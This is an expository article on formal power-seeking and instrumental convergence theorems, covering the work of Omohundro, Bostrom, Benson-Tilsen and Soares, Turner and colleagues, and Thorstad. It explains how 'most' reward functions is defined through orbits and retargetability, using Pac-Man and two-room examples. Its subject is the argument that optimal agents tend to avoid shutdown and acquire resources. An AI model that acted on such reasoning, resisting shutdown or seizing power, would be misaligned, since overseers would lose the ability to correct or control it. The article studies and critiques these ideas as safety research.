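# How power-seeking theorems define "most" reward functions

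## What the power-seeking theorems claim, and why "most" needs a definition

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results showing that, under various conditions, most goals make it best for an agent to avoid shutdown, keep options open or otherwise gain power. Power here means roughly the ability to achieve many different goals. The theorems come from AI safety research, where people want to predict how capable AI systems will behave without knowing exactly what goals those systems have. Because there are infinitely many possible goals, a claim about "most" of them has no meaning until "most" is defined.

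### The informal claim

The idea is older than the theorems. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The paper came out in conference proceedings in February 2008, and later authors cite it by that year.

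The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to it. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Self-preservation is the simplest example. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

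Bostrom paired this with a claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. For example, a very intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. If that is right, nobody can infer an AI system's goals from its intelligence, so a prediction about its behaviour has to hold across the whole range of goals it might have. Omohundro wrote of "almost all systems" and Bostrom of "a wide range", but neither gave a way to measure the range.

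Some readers found the argument obvious, while others found it absurd. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) described the earlier arguments as "primarily philosophical" and set out to support them with mathematics. They were responding to people who held that intelligent systems would necessarily become ethical, or that resources are so plentiful that a powerful machine would leave people alone. Another common objection is that the worry comes from imagining that machines have a human appetite for power. A proof in a model that assumes no psychology answers that objection, at least for the model, and can also show where the informal argument fails. Alex Turner, who wrote several of the later theorems, told the podcast AXRP that the claim could have turned out to be false, and that it is false under some narrow conditions.

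Benson-Tilsen and Soares published their theorems in 2016. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) then studied the question in the standard model of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Later authors cite the 2021 version of their paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli published further results in 2022, as did Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár in 2023. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) objected that the earlier theorems assume too much about the agent's goals and surroundings, and proved results for a more general kind of choice.

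### The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares

Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, spending resources and sometimes gaining new ones. It tries to maximize its utility, which is the sum of separate scores for the final state of each region. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, meaning its score there is the same whatever happens. Suppose also that harvesting the region returns at least the resources it uses, and that the resources gained let the agent score higher in the other regions than it could without them. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. A strategy that leaves the region alone can at most match the best total score the other regions allow without outside resources. Harvesting beats that total without lowering the score in the harvested region, so leaving it alone is never optimal.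 The same holds for an agent that cares a little about the region, provided the gain in the other regions is larger than the most it could lose in this one.

Their worked example is a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits and the agent wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by region. It can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy and spend a unit to flip another bit. If the agent gives one region no weight, and the other regions contain enough 0s to flip, it burns all the bits there or all but one. If it does give the region weight, it sets the bits there to 1 or burns them, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, anyone living in the region who wanted a particular pattern of bits would not get it.

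The agent's scores for the other regions may vary freely as long as the conditions hold, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares put no measure on the resulting set of goals. They nonetheless conclude that "Most agents will have a strong incentive to pursue these goals". Their proof covers every agent that meets the conditions, but it doesn't show that most agents meet them. For example, if a region has only two possible states, the agent's two scores for it are a point in a square, and the agent is exactly indifferent only along the diagonal, which has no area. Allowing weak preferences widens the diagonal into a band, but the band's share of the square depends on the distribution chosen for the scores.

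### Markov decision processes and a small Pac-Man

Turner and colleagues work with a finite Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that moves among a finite set of states. In each state the agent takes an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, so one can write it as a list with one entry per state. They hold the states, actions and probabilities fixed, vary the reward function, and ask which actions are best for most reward functions.

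One of their examples is a position in the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. The player dies immediately by going left but can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by going another way. They keep the game's rules but drop its usual score, so the agent could have any goal.

A much smaller version has four states: a start, a ghost, a cherry and an apple. From the start, Pac-Man can move to any of the other three, which are terminal states, meaning he cannot leave them. The ghost represents death or shutdown, and the two fruits represent the things an agent could go on to do if it survived.

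A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Comparing policies requires a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later reward counts compared with immediate reward. Reward one step ahead counts γ times as much as reward now, reward two steps ahead counts γ² times as much, and so on. Turner and colleagues use these weights to summarise a policy by its visit distribution, the discounted time it spends in each state from a given start. If γ is 0.9 and Pac-Man walks into the ghost, he spends 1 unit of time at the start and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 units with the ghost. With the states in the order start, ghost, cherry, apple, the visit distribution is (1, 9, 0, 0). Going for the cherry gives (1, 0, 9, 0) and going for the apple gives (1, 0, 0, 9).

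A policy's total discounted reward is the sum of each entry in its visit distribution times the matching entry in the reward function. An optimal policy maximizes this total. For a given reward function, the total depends only on the policy's visit distribution, so the theorems treat each visit distribution as one "option". At the start, Pac-Man has three options, one in which he dies and two in which he survives. At the ghost, his only option is to stay there.

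The start contributes the same amount to all three totals, so Pac-Man should go to whichever terminal state has the highest reward, at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. If the ghost has reward 0, the cherry 1 and the apple 0.5, he should take the cherry. If the ghost has reward 1 and each fruit 0, he should go straight to the ghost and die. In a real maze, the agent also collects reward along the way and some outcomes are further away than others, so the discount rate matters. Turner and colleagues get their most widely applicable result by using average reward over unlimited time, where reward collected along the way doesn't count.

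### Infinitely many reward functions

The reward function that gives reward only for being caught by the ghost is a counterexample to any claim that all reward functions favour survival, so a theorem can claim only that most do. In the small Pac-Man this looks easy to establish, because there are two ways to survive and one way to die.

Counting can't show that more reward functions favour a fruit than favour the ghost, because both groups are infinite and equally large. Swapping the ghost's number with the cherry's turns any function that makes the ghost best into one that makes the cherry best. This pairs the ghost functions exactly with the cherry functions and leaves over all the functions that favour the apple. If the sets were finite, the leftovers would prove that more functions favour a fruit. But because they are infinite, one can also pair the ghost functions with all the functions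 that favour either fruit, just as the even numbers pair off with all the whole numbers.

The natural next step is to measure volume, treating a list of three rewards as a point in three-dimensional space. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen explains in *Laws and Symmetry* that length, area and volume extend to spaces of any dimension in only one way that keeps a region's size the same when it is moved. Under that measure the whole space is infinitely large, but probabilities have to add up to 1, so one cannot pick a reward function uniformly at random from all of them. Confining every reward to the range from 0 to 1 makes the total volume finite, but one then has to decide on what scale the rewards are uniform.

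That decision matters more than it seems to. Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* illustrates this with van Fraassen's cube factory, which makes cubes with sides between 0 and 2 centimetres. Nothing more is known about the factory. If side length is uniformly distributed, the probability that the next cube has a side below 1 centimetre is 1/2. But the cubes have volumes between 0 and 8 cubic centimetres, and a cube with a side below 1 centimetre has a volume below 1 cubic centimetre, so if volume is uniformly distributed, the probability is 1/8. Both distributions spread the probability evenly, and the description of the factory gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

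The same shift can reverse a claim about "most" reward functions. If Pac-Man's three rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the ghost is best with probability 1/3, which matches the intuition. If the cube of the ghost's reward is uniform instead, and the fruits are unchanged, the ghost's reward still lies between 0 and 1, but the ghost is best with probability 3/5, so most reward functions favour dying. Cubing all three rewards returns the probability to 1/3, since only their order matters. The reversal comes from treating the ghost differently from the fruits, which the word "most" does not by itself rule out. Turner and colleagues give an extreme case in which all the probability is on a single reward function that rewards only one state, so the optimal action is whichever one leads to that state.

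Any definition of "most" must choose, or find a way to avoid choosing, how reward sizes are spread and what counts as one state or outcome. The second choice can change the result even when the maze and the player's moves stay the same. If the small Pac-Man example treats the cherry and the apple as one "fruit" state, it has two terminal states instead of three, and independent uniform rewards make the ghost best with probability 1/2. If it instead keeps the fruits separate and records which of the game's four ghosts caught the player, there are four ways to die and two to survive, and death is best with probability 2/3.

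Total ignorance of the agent's goals does not seem to remove the need for such choices, even if we try to treat all possibilities alike. John Norton argues in *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008) that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution. For Norton, someone who is completely ignorant has the same degree of belief in an outcome as in each of its parts, and so believes in "fruit", "cherry" and "apple" equally. Probabilities cannot do this, because the probability of fruit is the sum of the other two, and all three can be equal only if they are zero. Schwarz is more sympathetic to the principle of indifference, the rule that similar possibilities deserve equal probability. If a gardener, a butler and a cook are the only suspects in a murder and there is no further evidence, it would be strange not to suspect them about equally. That seems right, but it depends on already having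 a list of suspects.

One could also define "most" by simplicity. The wiki article *Instrumental convergence* calls a strategy convergent when it is likely to be best for "most compactly describable goals", which excludes the long, arbitrary lists of numbers that make up nearly all reward functions. Which goals count as compact depends on the language used to describe them, and, as Schwarz points out, a suitably contrived language can express any theory in a single letter.

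The theorems use other rules. Some assume that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Others compare each reward function only with its permutations, the functions obtained by reshuffling its values among the states, and so need no assumption about how reward sizes are distributed. Turner and Tadepalli extend this comparison to decision procedures that need not be optimal, and Tarsney allows many distributions as long as they treat all outcomes alike. All these rules take the list of states or outcomes as given.

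## Comparing a reward function with its own permutations

One way to define "most" is to draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution and ask which choice is more likely to be optimal. But this means assuming that rewards are independent, which leaves out goals whose rewards go together, such as one that values fruit of any kind. Turner and colleagues avoid the assumption by comparing a reward function only with its permutations, the finitely many functions made by moving its rewards around between the states. They prove that, in certain environments, at least as many members of any such group favour keeping options open as favour the opposite.

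### Orbits

A permutation is a relabelling of the states. Applying one to a reward function reassigns its rewards among the states, for example by swapping the cherry's reward with the ghost's. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all distinct reward functions that permutations can make from it, including the function itself.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, work through the small Pac-Man example. They start from a reward of 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. The orbit has six members:

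| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is best under two of the six permutations and survival under four. Permutations can also move the start's reward. If all four rewards are different, the orbit has 24 members, with survival best under 16 and death under 8, because whichever reward the start gets, the other three can be arranged in six ways with the same split.

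Repeated rewards make the orbit smaller. If the ghost, cherry and apple have rewards 10, 0 and 0, the orbit has three members, and death is optimal in one and survival in two. With rewards 10, 10 and 0, the orbit also has three members. Survival is strictly better in one, and the ghost ties with a fruit in the other two. If all three rewards are equal, the orbit has one member and every outcome is equally good. These cases cover every reward function for three outcomes, so no orbit has more members that favor death than members that favor survival.

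The argument uses the same swap that failed for the infinite set of all reward functions. Exchanging the ghost's and the cherry's rewards pairs the two functions that favour the ghost with the two that favour the cherry, leaving over the two that favour the apple. Because there are only six functions, the two left over are enough to show that more of them favour a fruit than favour the ghost. Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit, and an environment with n states has no orbit larger than n × (n − 1) × … × 1, so the orbits divide the infinite set into finite groups in which a majority can be counted.

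### The definition of "most"

Definition 6.5 in the paper by Turner and colleagues turns this into a general relation between two quantities that depend on the reward function, such as whether survival is optimal and whether death is optimal, each scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first quantity is greater than or equal to the second "for most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members make the first larger as make the second larger. Members that make the two equal are not counted.

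The definition counts reward functions within one orbit at a time, and its condition must hold in every orbit. The number of orbits and the likelihood of each one therefore don't matter. This is more demanding than a majority of the whole set. For example, a designer cannot escape the result by using only rewards between 0 and 1, only whole numbers, or only functions that reward a single state. Each of these families consists of complete orbits, and survival does at least as well as death in all of them. But if a family includes only part of an orbit, every function in it can still favor death, as with the functions that give the ghost the highest reward. To allow for such restrictions, the later paper *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) keeps the idea of an orbit but includes only the permutations that lie in a chosen set of reward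 functions.

Every reward function in an orbit counts equally, however likely anyone is to specify it as a goal. Counting permutations instead of distinct functions gives the same proportions, because each function in the orbit arises from the same number of permutations. For example, the six permutations of the rewards 10, 0 and 0 produce each of the three distinct functions twice.

The formal definition applies to probability distributions over reward functions, and a single reward function is the special case where one function has probability 1. Permuting a distribution changes which state gets which part of it. In the earlier example, only the ghost's reward has a cube that is uniformly distributed, so death is best with probability 3/5. Ignoring the start state, the orbit of this distribution has three members, because the state with the different reward distribution can be the ghost,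 the cherry or the apple. If it is one of the fruits, that fruit is best with probability 3/5 and the ghost with probability only 1/5. The original distribution therefore reverses the usual conclusion, but the other two members of its orbit support it.

The inequality in the definition means "at least as many". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes it that way in words but prints a strict inequality in the formula. The strict version could never hold, because a reward function that gives every state the same reward is the only member of its orbit and makes every choice equally good, so the inequality would require zero to be greater than zero.

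### Why the larger set of options cannot lose

Checking cases is enough for three outcomes, but not for environments where the agent moves through many states. For these, Turner and colleagues need to define precisely when one choice leaves at least as many options as another.

In their main example, the agent starts in a state where it can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It cannot go back. Each room has an entrance that leads to two inner states, which we can call L1 and L2 on the left and R1 and R2 on the right. In the right room, the agent can stay in either inner state or move between them. The left room is the same, except that from L2 the agent must return to L1 on the next step.

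The left room offers four options (visit distributions). The agent can go to L1 and stay, go to L1 and alternate with L2, go to L2 and then settle in L1, or go to L2 and alternate. The right room offers six options. Four are the counterparts of these, and the other two are to go to R2 and stay, or to go to R1 and then settle in R2.

Swapping each state of the left room with its counterpart on the right, while leaving the start and shutdown states fixed, turns each of the four left options into one of the six right options. One set of options "contains a copy of" another if some permutation turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. The permutation may only swap states in pairs or leave them fixed. The agent must spend the same discounted time in corresponding states, so a two-step journey is not a copy of a three-step one.

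The proof starts with any reward function r under which the best left option beats the best right option. Swapping the two rooms' rewards gives a second function, r*.

1. Every left option has a copy on the right, which earns under r* exactly what the original earned under r. So the best right option under r* earns at least as much as the best left option did under r.
2. Exchanging the rooms twice puts everything back. A left option therefore earns under r* what its copy on the right earned under r, which is at most what the best right option earned under r.
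3. By assumption, left beat right under r. Putting the three facts in order gives: best left under r* ≤ best right under r < best left under r ≤ best right under r*. So right is strictly better under r*.
4. The function r* belongs to the same orbit as r, and two different functions never produce the same r*, because exchanging the rooms again recovers the function one started with.

In an orbit, each reward function that favours the left room thus has its own partner that favours the right room, so those favouring the left cannot outnumber those favouring the right. The states are exchanged in pairs because Step 2 needs a permutation that undoes itself when applied twice, which a cycle of three states would not do. The same chain of inequalities works for a distribution over reward functions if we replace the best total with the probability that a room is optimal.

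A reward function that favours the right room can have a partner that also favours it. Let R2 have reward 1, L1 have reward 0.8 and every other state have reward 0, with a discount rate of 0.9. The best return is 8.1 in the right room and 6.48 in the left. After the exchange, R1 has reward 0.8 and L2 has reward 1. The agent can visit L2 only every other step, so the best return in the left room is 4.26, compared with 6.48 in the right. Both functions favour the right room, so strictly more members of their orbit favour the right room than the left.

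### Keeping options open at any discount rate

Two propositions follow from this argument. Proposition 6.6 concerns POWER, which Turner and colleagues define as the normalised optimal value obtainable from a state, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. Normalising removes the reward of the state itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next, and rescales the rest into a weighted average of the rewards it collects afterwards. If the options at one state contain a copy of those at another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions with bounded rewards. The copy can leave out dominated options, meaning those that are not the single best option for any reward function. Alternating between R1 and R2 is dominated because staying in the better of the two is always at least as good.

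Proposition 6.9 compares two actions when the options that follow the first contain a copy of the options that follow the second. If, from its current state, the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of them, then the first action is optimal for at least as many members of each orbit as the second at every discount rate from 0 to 1. If the agent cannot return to its current state after taking the second action, the first also leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions.

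The proviso about other ways of reaching the states ensures that the exchange doesn't change the value of a third choice. In the two-room environment, the exchange leaves the shutdown state's reward unchanged, so if the left room was at least as good as shutdown before the exchange, the right room is at least as good as shutdown afterwards. If the shutdown state were instead a passage leading to L1, exchanging the rewards could make the passage better than either room, and the right room would then be better than the left without being optimal.

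When the first action also has an undominated option outside the copy, such as staying in R2, the relation doesn't hold in reverse. This means the first action strictly wins in at least one orbit, but not necessarily in most of them.

The proposition fits small, regular environments best. Turner and colleagues also suggest that it applies to a robot in a room with a vase. Most reward functions would not favour breaking the vase straight away, because whatever the robot can do with a broken vase has a counterpart with an intact one, and an intact vase can still be broken later. But Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries the proposition needs as hard to satisfy. In the Pac-Man maze, for example, dying takes one step, after which the player stays dead. To match that option, the maze would need another place, also one step away, where the player could stay for ever.

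The requirement matters. In a version of the game with two corridor states between the start and the fruits, the player can die in one step, or walk for two steps and choose from thousands of fruits on the third. The orbit of a reward function that gives 0 to one state and 1 to every other has one member for each place the 0 can go. If the ghost has the 0, the player should survive. If either corridor state has it, the player should die, because the ghost gives a reward of 1 at every step while the walk loses one step's reward. If a fruit has it, the player can choose another fruit without loss, and a 0 at the start affects every choice equally. Dying is therefore strictly better for two reward functions in the orbit and surviving for only one, at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1 and however many fruits there are.

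Counting the members of this orbit ignores how strongly each one favours an outcome. At a discount rate of 0.99, two members favour death, by 0.99 and 0.98, and one favours survival, by 99. Survival is therefore far better on average over the orbit, even though more members favour death.

### Average reward and shutdown

The corridor no longer matters if the agent maximizes average reward. In the last example, survival and death then tie under the two reward functions that favoured death, leaving one that favours survival and none that favours death. Theorem 6.13, the paper's main result, is about this case.

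The theorem uses the long-run fraction of time that a policy spends in each state, which Turner and colleagues call a recurrent state distribution, instead of discounted visits. Settling in L1 is one such pattern, and spending half the time in L1 and half in L2 is another. The theorem compares two sets of long-run patterns that the agent can bring about from its current state, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. It also requires that the states in these patterns appear in no other undominated long-run pattern available to the agent, so that exchanging their rewards again leaves the value of those other patterns unchanged. Then for most reward functions, in the orbit sense, it is optimal to end up in the larger set if it is optimal to end up in either. That is, each orbit has at least as many members for which only the larger set contains an optimal pattern as members for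 which only the smaller one does.

The theorem no longer requires the paths to the long-run patterns to match, so it covers many more environments. One example is a robot that can move freely through three similar rooms. Its position consists of a room number and a place in the room, and changing the room number turns the long-run patterns of one room into those of another. So average-optimal robots tend to end up in one of the first two rooms rather than the third. More generally, the theorem applies when two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. Such choices seem common in environments where some actions are irreversible.

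Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state in which the agent can stay. Suppose the agent can reach either of two different states with certainty and then stay there. For most reward functions, ending up in the first state is no better than ending up somewhere else. The proof swaps the rewards of the two states. Third options don't need separate treatment, because "somewhere else" includes everything but the first state. If there is a third state of this kind, the converse fails, so in some orbits ending up somewhere else is better for strictly more reward functions than ending up in the first state.

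This claim is about where the agent ends up, so the agent may still pass through a state it tends not to end up in. A robot that tends not to stay in the centre of a room forever may still cross the centre any number of times. But if the model represents shutdown as a terminal state, the agent can never leave it, so an agent that ends up elsewhere must have avoided shutdown completely. The same reasoning applies to the real Pac-Man maze, where average-optimal policies tend not to go left to an immediate death.

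Thorstad gives a reward function for the two-room environment under which an agent should shut down. It assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of L1 and L2, 1 to each of R1 and R2, and 0 to the start and the two entrances. Its orbit has 1,680 members. At average reward, shutdown is the only best outcome for 321 of them, something else is better for 1,210, and the remaining 149 are ties. The corollary guarantees only that the second count is no smaller than the first. As Thorstad points out, these counts don't change what an agent with the original function should do, because it maximizes that function and not a permuted one.

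Randomness is harder to handle than distance. Suppose the ghosts in the maze move at random, and each final state records where they were. Pac-Man can still be sure of dying in a particular way by walking into an adjacent ghost. But if he survives, no policy can guarantee a particular final state, so every surviving pattern spreads its probability over several states. A pattern that is spread out cannot be a copy of one that is certain, so neither the theorem nor the corollary applies, even though the intuition about survival is unchanged. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can break the similarity they require, and they leave "almost similar" sets to future work. They also leave open how the results for average reward connect to discount rates just below 1, and the corridor example shows that the connection cannot be automatic.

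### From orbits to independent rewards

The relation holds for every distribution, or every bounded one where POWER is concerned, so there is no need to choose one. This includes distributions with correlated rewards. If the cherry and the apple always have the same reward and the ghost's is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, death and survival are each optimal with probability 1/2, so this member of the orbit is a tie. In the other two members, the ghost always has the same reward as one of the fruits, so survival is always optimal and death is optimal only half the time.

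Comparing a reward function with its own permutations also removes the need to choose a scale for rewards. Applying one strictly increasing function, such as cubing, to every reward and then permuting gives the same result as permuting first and then cubing, so the orbit of 10, 5 and 0 becomes the orbit of 1000, 125 and 0. A statement about every orbit therefore holds whatever the scale. In a larger environment, cubing can change which policy is optimal, and so change the counts within an orbit, but the larger set of options is still optimal for at least as many reward functions in the orbit as the smaller set.

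Transforming one state's reward differently from the others' doesn't have this property. Cubing only the ghost's reward in the table of six functions changes its values to 1000, 1000, 125, 125, 0 and 0, and death is now best in four of the six. But these six functions now come from three different orbits, those of 1000, 5 and 0, of 125, 10 and 0, and of 0, 10 and 5. Survival is best in four of the six functions in each complete orbit. The orbit relation thus excludes the examples in which rescaling the ghost's reward alone made death more common, but it does so by requiring that every state be treated the same way.

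Lemma B.3 applies the orbit result to independent random rewards. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so it is the only member of its orbit. At least half the members of any orbit must agree with the relation or be tied, so this single member must agree or be tied. If, by the orbit result, survival is at least as good as death for most reward functions, then survival is also at least as likely as death to be optimal under any such joint distribution, whether the individual rewards are uniform, normal or anything else. The same argument applies to correlated rewards if permuting the states leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

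The proofs also show that if the larger set has an extra undominated option, it is strictly more likely to be optimal under every continuous, bounded distribution with independent, identically distributed rewards. Turner and colleagues use this to show that the relation doesn't hold in reverse, since the orbit of one such distribution is a sufficient counterexample.

A result about independent rewards doesn't prove a majority in every orbit, but it can rule one out. In one small environment, an action leads to more POWER for most reward functions. When rewards are independent and uniform, though, that action is optimal with probability only 1/3, and the alternative is optimal with probability 2/3. By the lemma, the action cannot be optimal for most reward functions in the orbit sense. So an action that gains POWER isn't necessarily optimal, and some agents do better by not seeking POWER.

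### What the relation leaves open

A result of this kind can hold even when there is an exact tie, and not only for constant rewards. In the two-room environment, the eight reward functions that give 1 to a single state and 0 to the other seven form an orbit. At any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, the left room is optimal if the rewarded state is L1, L2 or the left room's entrance, and the right room is optimal for the three corresponding states on its side. If the start or the shutdown state has the reward, the two rooms do equally well. The count is three to three, although the right room offers strictly more options. "Most" therefore suggests a larger margin than the definition requires. Turner and Tadepalli later strengthened the definition to majorities of n to one, which need additional conditions.

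The comparisons also hold only pair by pair. In the two-room environment, the right room has at least as much POWER as the left for most reward functions, and the left has at least as much as the shutdown state for most. But the three states may not be in that order for most reward functions, because those that satisfy one comparison may not satisfy the other. For a single reward function, the POWER of a terminal state is its reward. In the Pac-Man table, the cherry has more than the ghost in three of the six functions, and the apple has more than the cherry in three. Both are true in only one, where the ghost has 0, the cherry 5 and the apple 10.

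Proposition 6.9 is similarly limited when an agent faces several choices in turn, because it compares two actions in one state. The majority at one fork may consist of different members of the orbit from the majority at the next, so a reward function that favours keeping options open at the first fork may favour closing them at the second. Even if the proposition applies at every fork in an environment, there may be few reward functions that favour the more open choice at all of them.

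## Retargetability: counting the settings of any decision procedure

The orbit results so far assume that the agent follows an optimal policy. Real agents make mistakes, stop searching early, and may not pursue the reward their designers wrote down. Turner and Tadepalli drop this assumption by defining "most" over the settings of a parameter that steers a decision procedure, which can be anything that turns a setting into a choice. They call the procedure retargetable if permuting the setting can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another, and they prove that retargetability is enough for a majority in every orbit.

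### Settings in place of reward functions

Turner and Tadepalli write the parameter as θ and the set of its allowed values as Θ. For a set of outcomes X, p(X | θ) is the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in X when its setting is θ. In the small Pac-Man example, let A contain only the ghost and B contain the cherry and the apple. An optimal agent is a special case whose setting is a utility function, here a list with one number per outcome. It puts all its probability on the outcome with the highest number.

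Three cruder procedures show how little the new framework requires. The first ignores its setting and picks an outcome at random, so it survives with probability 2/3 for every θ. The second takes a whole number from 1 to 6 as its setting and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1. It has no utilities, and permutations reshuffle the six numbers, so the orbit of any setting contains all six. The procedure survives at five of them. The third, which Turner and Tadepalli call stubborn, always goes to the ghost.

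The random procedure and the one that responds to its setting are retargetable from the ghost to the fruits. The stubborn procedure is not, because it favours the ghost and no change of setting moves it. The random procedure qualifies trivially, because the condition applies only to settings at which a procedure favours the ghost, and the random procedure never does. A procedure that always picked the cherry would qualify for the same reason. So, despite the name, a retargetable procedure need not respond to its setting, as long as some permutation moves it to the fruits whenever it favours the ghost.

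### The definitions

Definition 3.1 extends the concept of an orbit to settings. The orbit of θ inside Θ contains only the permuted versions of θ that belong to Θ.

The restriction can matter a good deal. Suppose Pac-Man's designers would never give the cherry the highest utility. Four of the six permutations of 10, 5 and 0 remain. The ghost has the highest utility in two of them and the apple in the other two, so the majority for survival becomes an even split.

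Definition 3.2 adds a whole number n to the earlier definition of "most". The procedure favours B over A by n to one for most settings if every orbit inside Θ has at least n times as many settings that make B more likely than A as settings that make A more likely than B. Ties still don't count. The definition of Turner and colleagues is the case n = 1. An optimal Pac-Man satisfies the new definition with n = 2, because four permutations favour survival and two favour death.

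In the basic form of retargetability (Definition 3.3), a procedure is "simply retargetable" from A to B if a single permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. For an optimal Pac-Man, swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry is such a permutation. By Proposition 3.4, simple retargetability gives a majority with n = 1, provided Θ contains every permutation of each of its members.

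Larger majorities need several permutations at once. Definition 3.5 calls a procedure n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are n permutations that meet three conditions at every member favouring A:

1. Each of the n permutations produces a setting that favours B.
2. Each setting produced in this way belongs to Θ.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same setting, even if they start from different members.

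An optimal Pac-Man meets all three conditions with two permutations, one that swaps the ghost with the cherry and one that swaps the ghost with the apple. The resulting reward functions always differ, because one makes the cherry best and the other makes the apple best. If the designers never make the cherry best, the swap with the cherry violates the second condition and only one permutation is left.

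The third condition is less obvious, and Turner and Tadepalli construct a procedure to show why they need it. With utilities listed in the order ghost, cherry, apple, the procedure leads to death for (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and to survival for (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2). Exchanging the ghost's utility with either fruit's turns every fatal setting into a safe one, but different fatal settings lead to the same safe ones. For example, exchanging ghost and cherry in (1, 3, 2) gives (3, 1, 2), and so does exchanging ghost and apple in (2, 1, 3). Because of this overlap, the orbit has only three safe settings to its three fatal ones, even though two different exchanges make each fatal setting safe.

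### The counting argument

By Theorem 3.6, if a procedure is n-fold retargetable, then in every orbit inside Θ, the settings that favour B over A outnumber those that favour A over B by at least n to one. In the proof, a is the number of members of an arbitrary orbit that favour A.

1. Apply one of the n permutations to all of these members. By the first two conditions, each result is an allowed setting in the same orbit and favours B.
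2. A permutation can be undone, so it never turns two settings into one. The results are therefore a different settings.
3. Doing the same with all n permutations gives n groups of a settings. By the third condition, no setting appears in two groups.
4. The orbit thus has at least n × a members that favour B.

Let a and b be the numbers of orbit members that favour A and B. Since b is at least n × a, the members favouring A make up at most a/(a + na) = 1/(n + 1) of the orbit, and ties can only lower that share. So at least n/(n + 1) of the members favour B or are tied, which is 1/2 for n = 1, 2/3 for n = 2 and 99.9% for n = 999. If there are no ties, at least this share strictly favours B, but ties can make the strict share much smaller.

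The proof is short because the definition requires every setting that favours A to have n separate counterparts that favour B, and the majority then follows by counting. Showing that a given procedure meets the conditions is harder. Theorem 3.6 applies to any two sets A and B and does not involve power or an environment. Calling the choice of B power-seeking therefore requires a separate argument that the agent can reach the outcomes in B only by staying alive or gaining power.

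Turner and colleagues had left open whether having many more options makes the tendency stronger. Theorem D.11 shows that it does for average reward. If one set of long-run patterns contains n copies of another, and the earlier theorem's condition on other patterns holds, then in every orbit at least n times as many reward functions favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. In the two-room environment, the agent can settle in shutdown, L1, R1 or R2. Three of these four outcomes avoid shutdown, so avoiding it is optimal for at least three-quarters of every orbit. The count for Thorstad's reward function, 1,210 members against 321, exceeds the guaranteed three to one. For the Pac-Man maze, Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps "only one in a million" reward functions makes immediate death optimal, but this is an illustration and they don't count the maze's outcomes.

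The theorem guarantees only whole-number ratios of settings that lead to survival to settings that lead to death. With two ways to die and three to survive, the survival set has room for only one separate copy of the death set, so the guaranteed ratio is one to one. If all five outcomes are certain and have different utilities, direct counting gives a ratio of three to two for an optimal agent. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture a general version that allows fractions but do not prove it.

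Majorities of this kind can also form a cycle. Suppose a procedure with three settings chooses the ghost, cherry and apple with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 at the first setting, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 at the second, and 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 at the third. The ghost is more likely than the cherry at two of the three settings, the cherry is more likely than the apple at two, and the apple is more likely than the ghost at two. Each comparison is a two-to-one majority in the sense of Definition 3.2, so the relation cannot rank outcomes from most to least favoured for every procedure.

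### Six ways of choosing

Proposition A.11 proves the n-to-one majority for a list of familiar decision rules if B contains n copies of A. "Copy" has the same meaning here as in the optimal-policy theorems, with one relabelling for each of the n copies. Each relabelling must leave the other copies in place and the full set of available options unchanged. For example, the two fruits contain two copies of the ghost.

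Besides maximizing and minimizing utility, the list includes:

- Boltzmann choice, which picks each option with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its expected utility divided by a "temperature". A low temperature makes it close to maximizing and a high one makes it close to random.
- Satisficing, which picks at random among the options whose expected utility reaches a threshold.
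- Best of k, which draws k options at random, allowing repeats, and takes the best of them.
- Quantilizing, which picks at random from the top fraction of options, ranked by expected utility.

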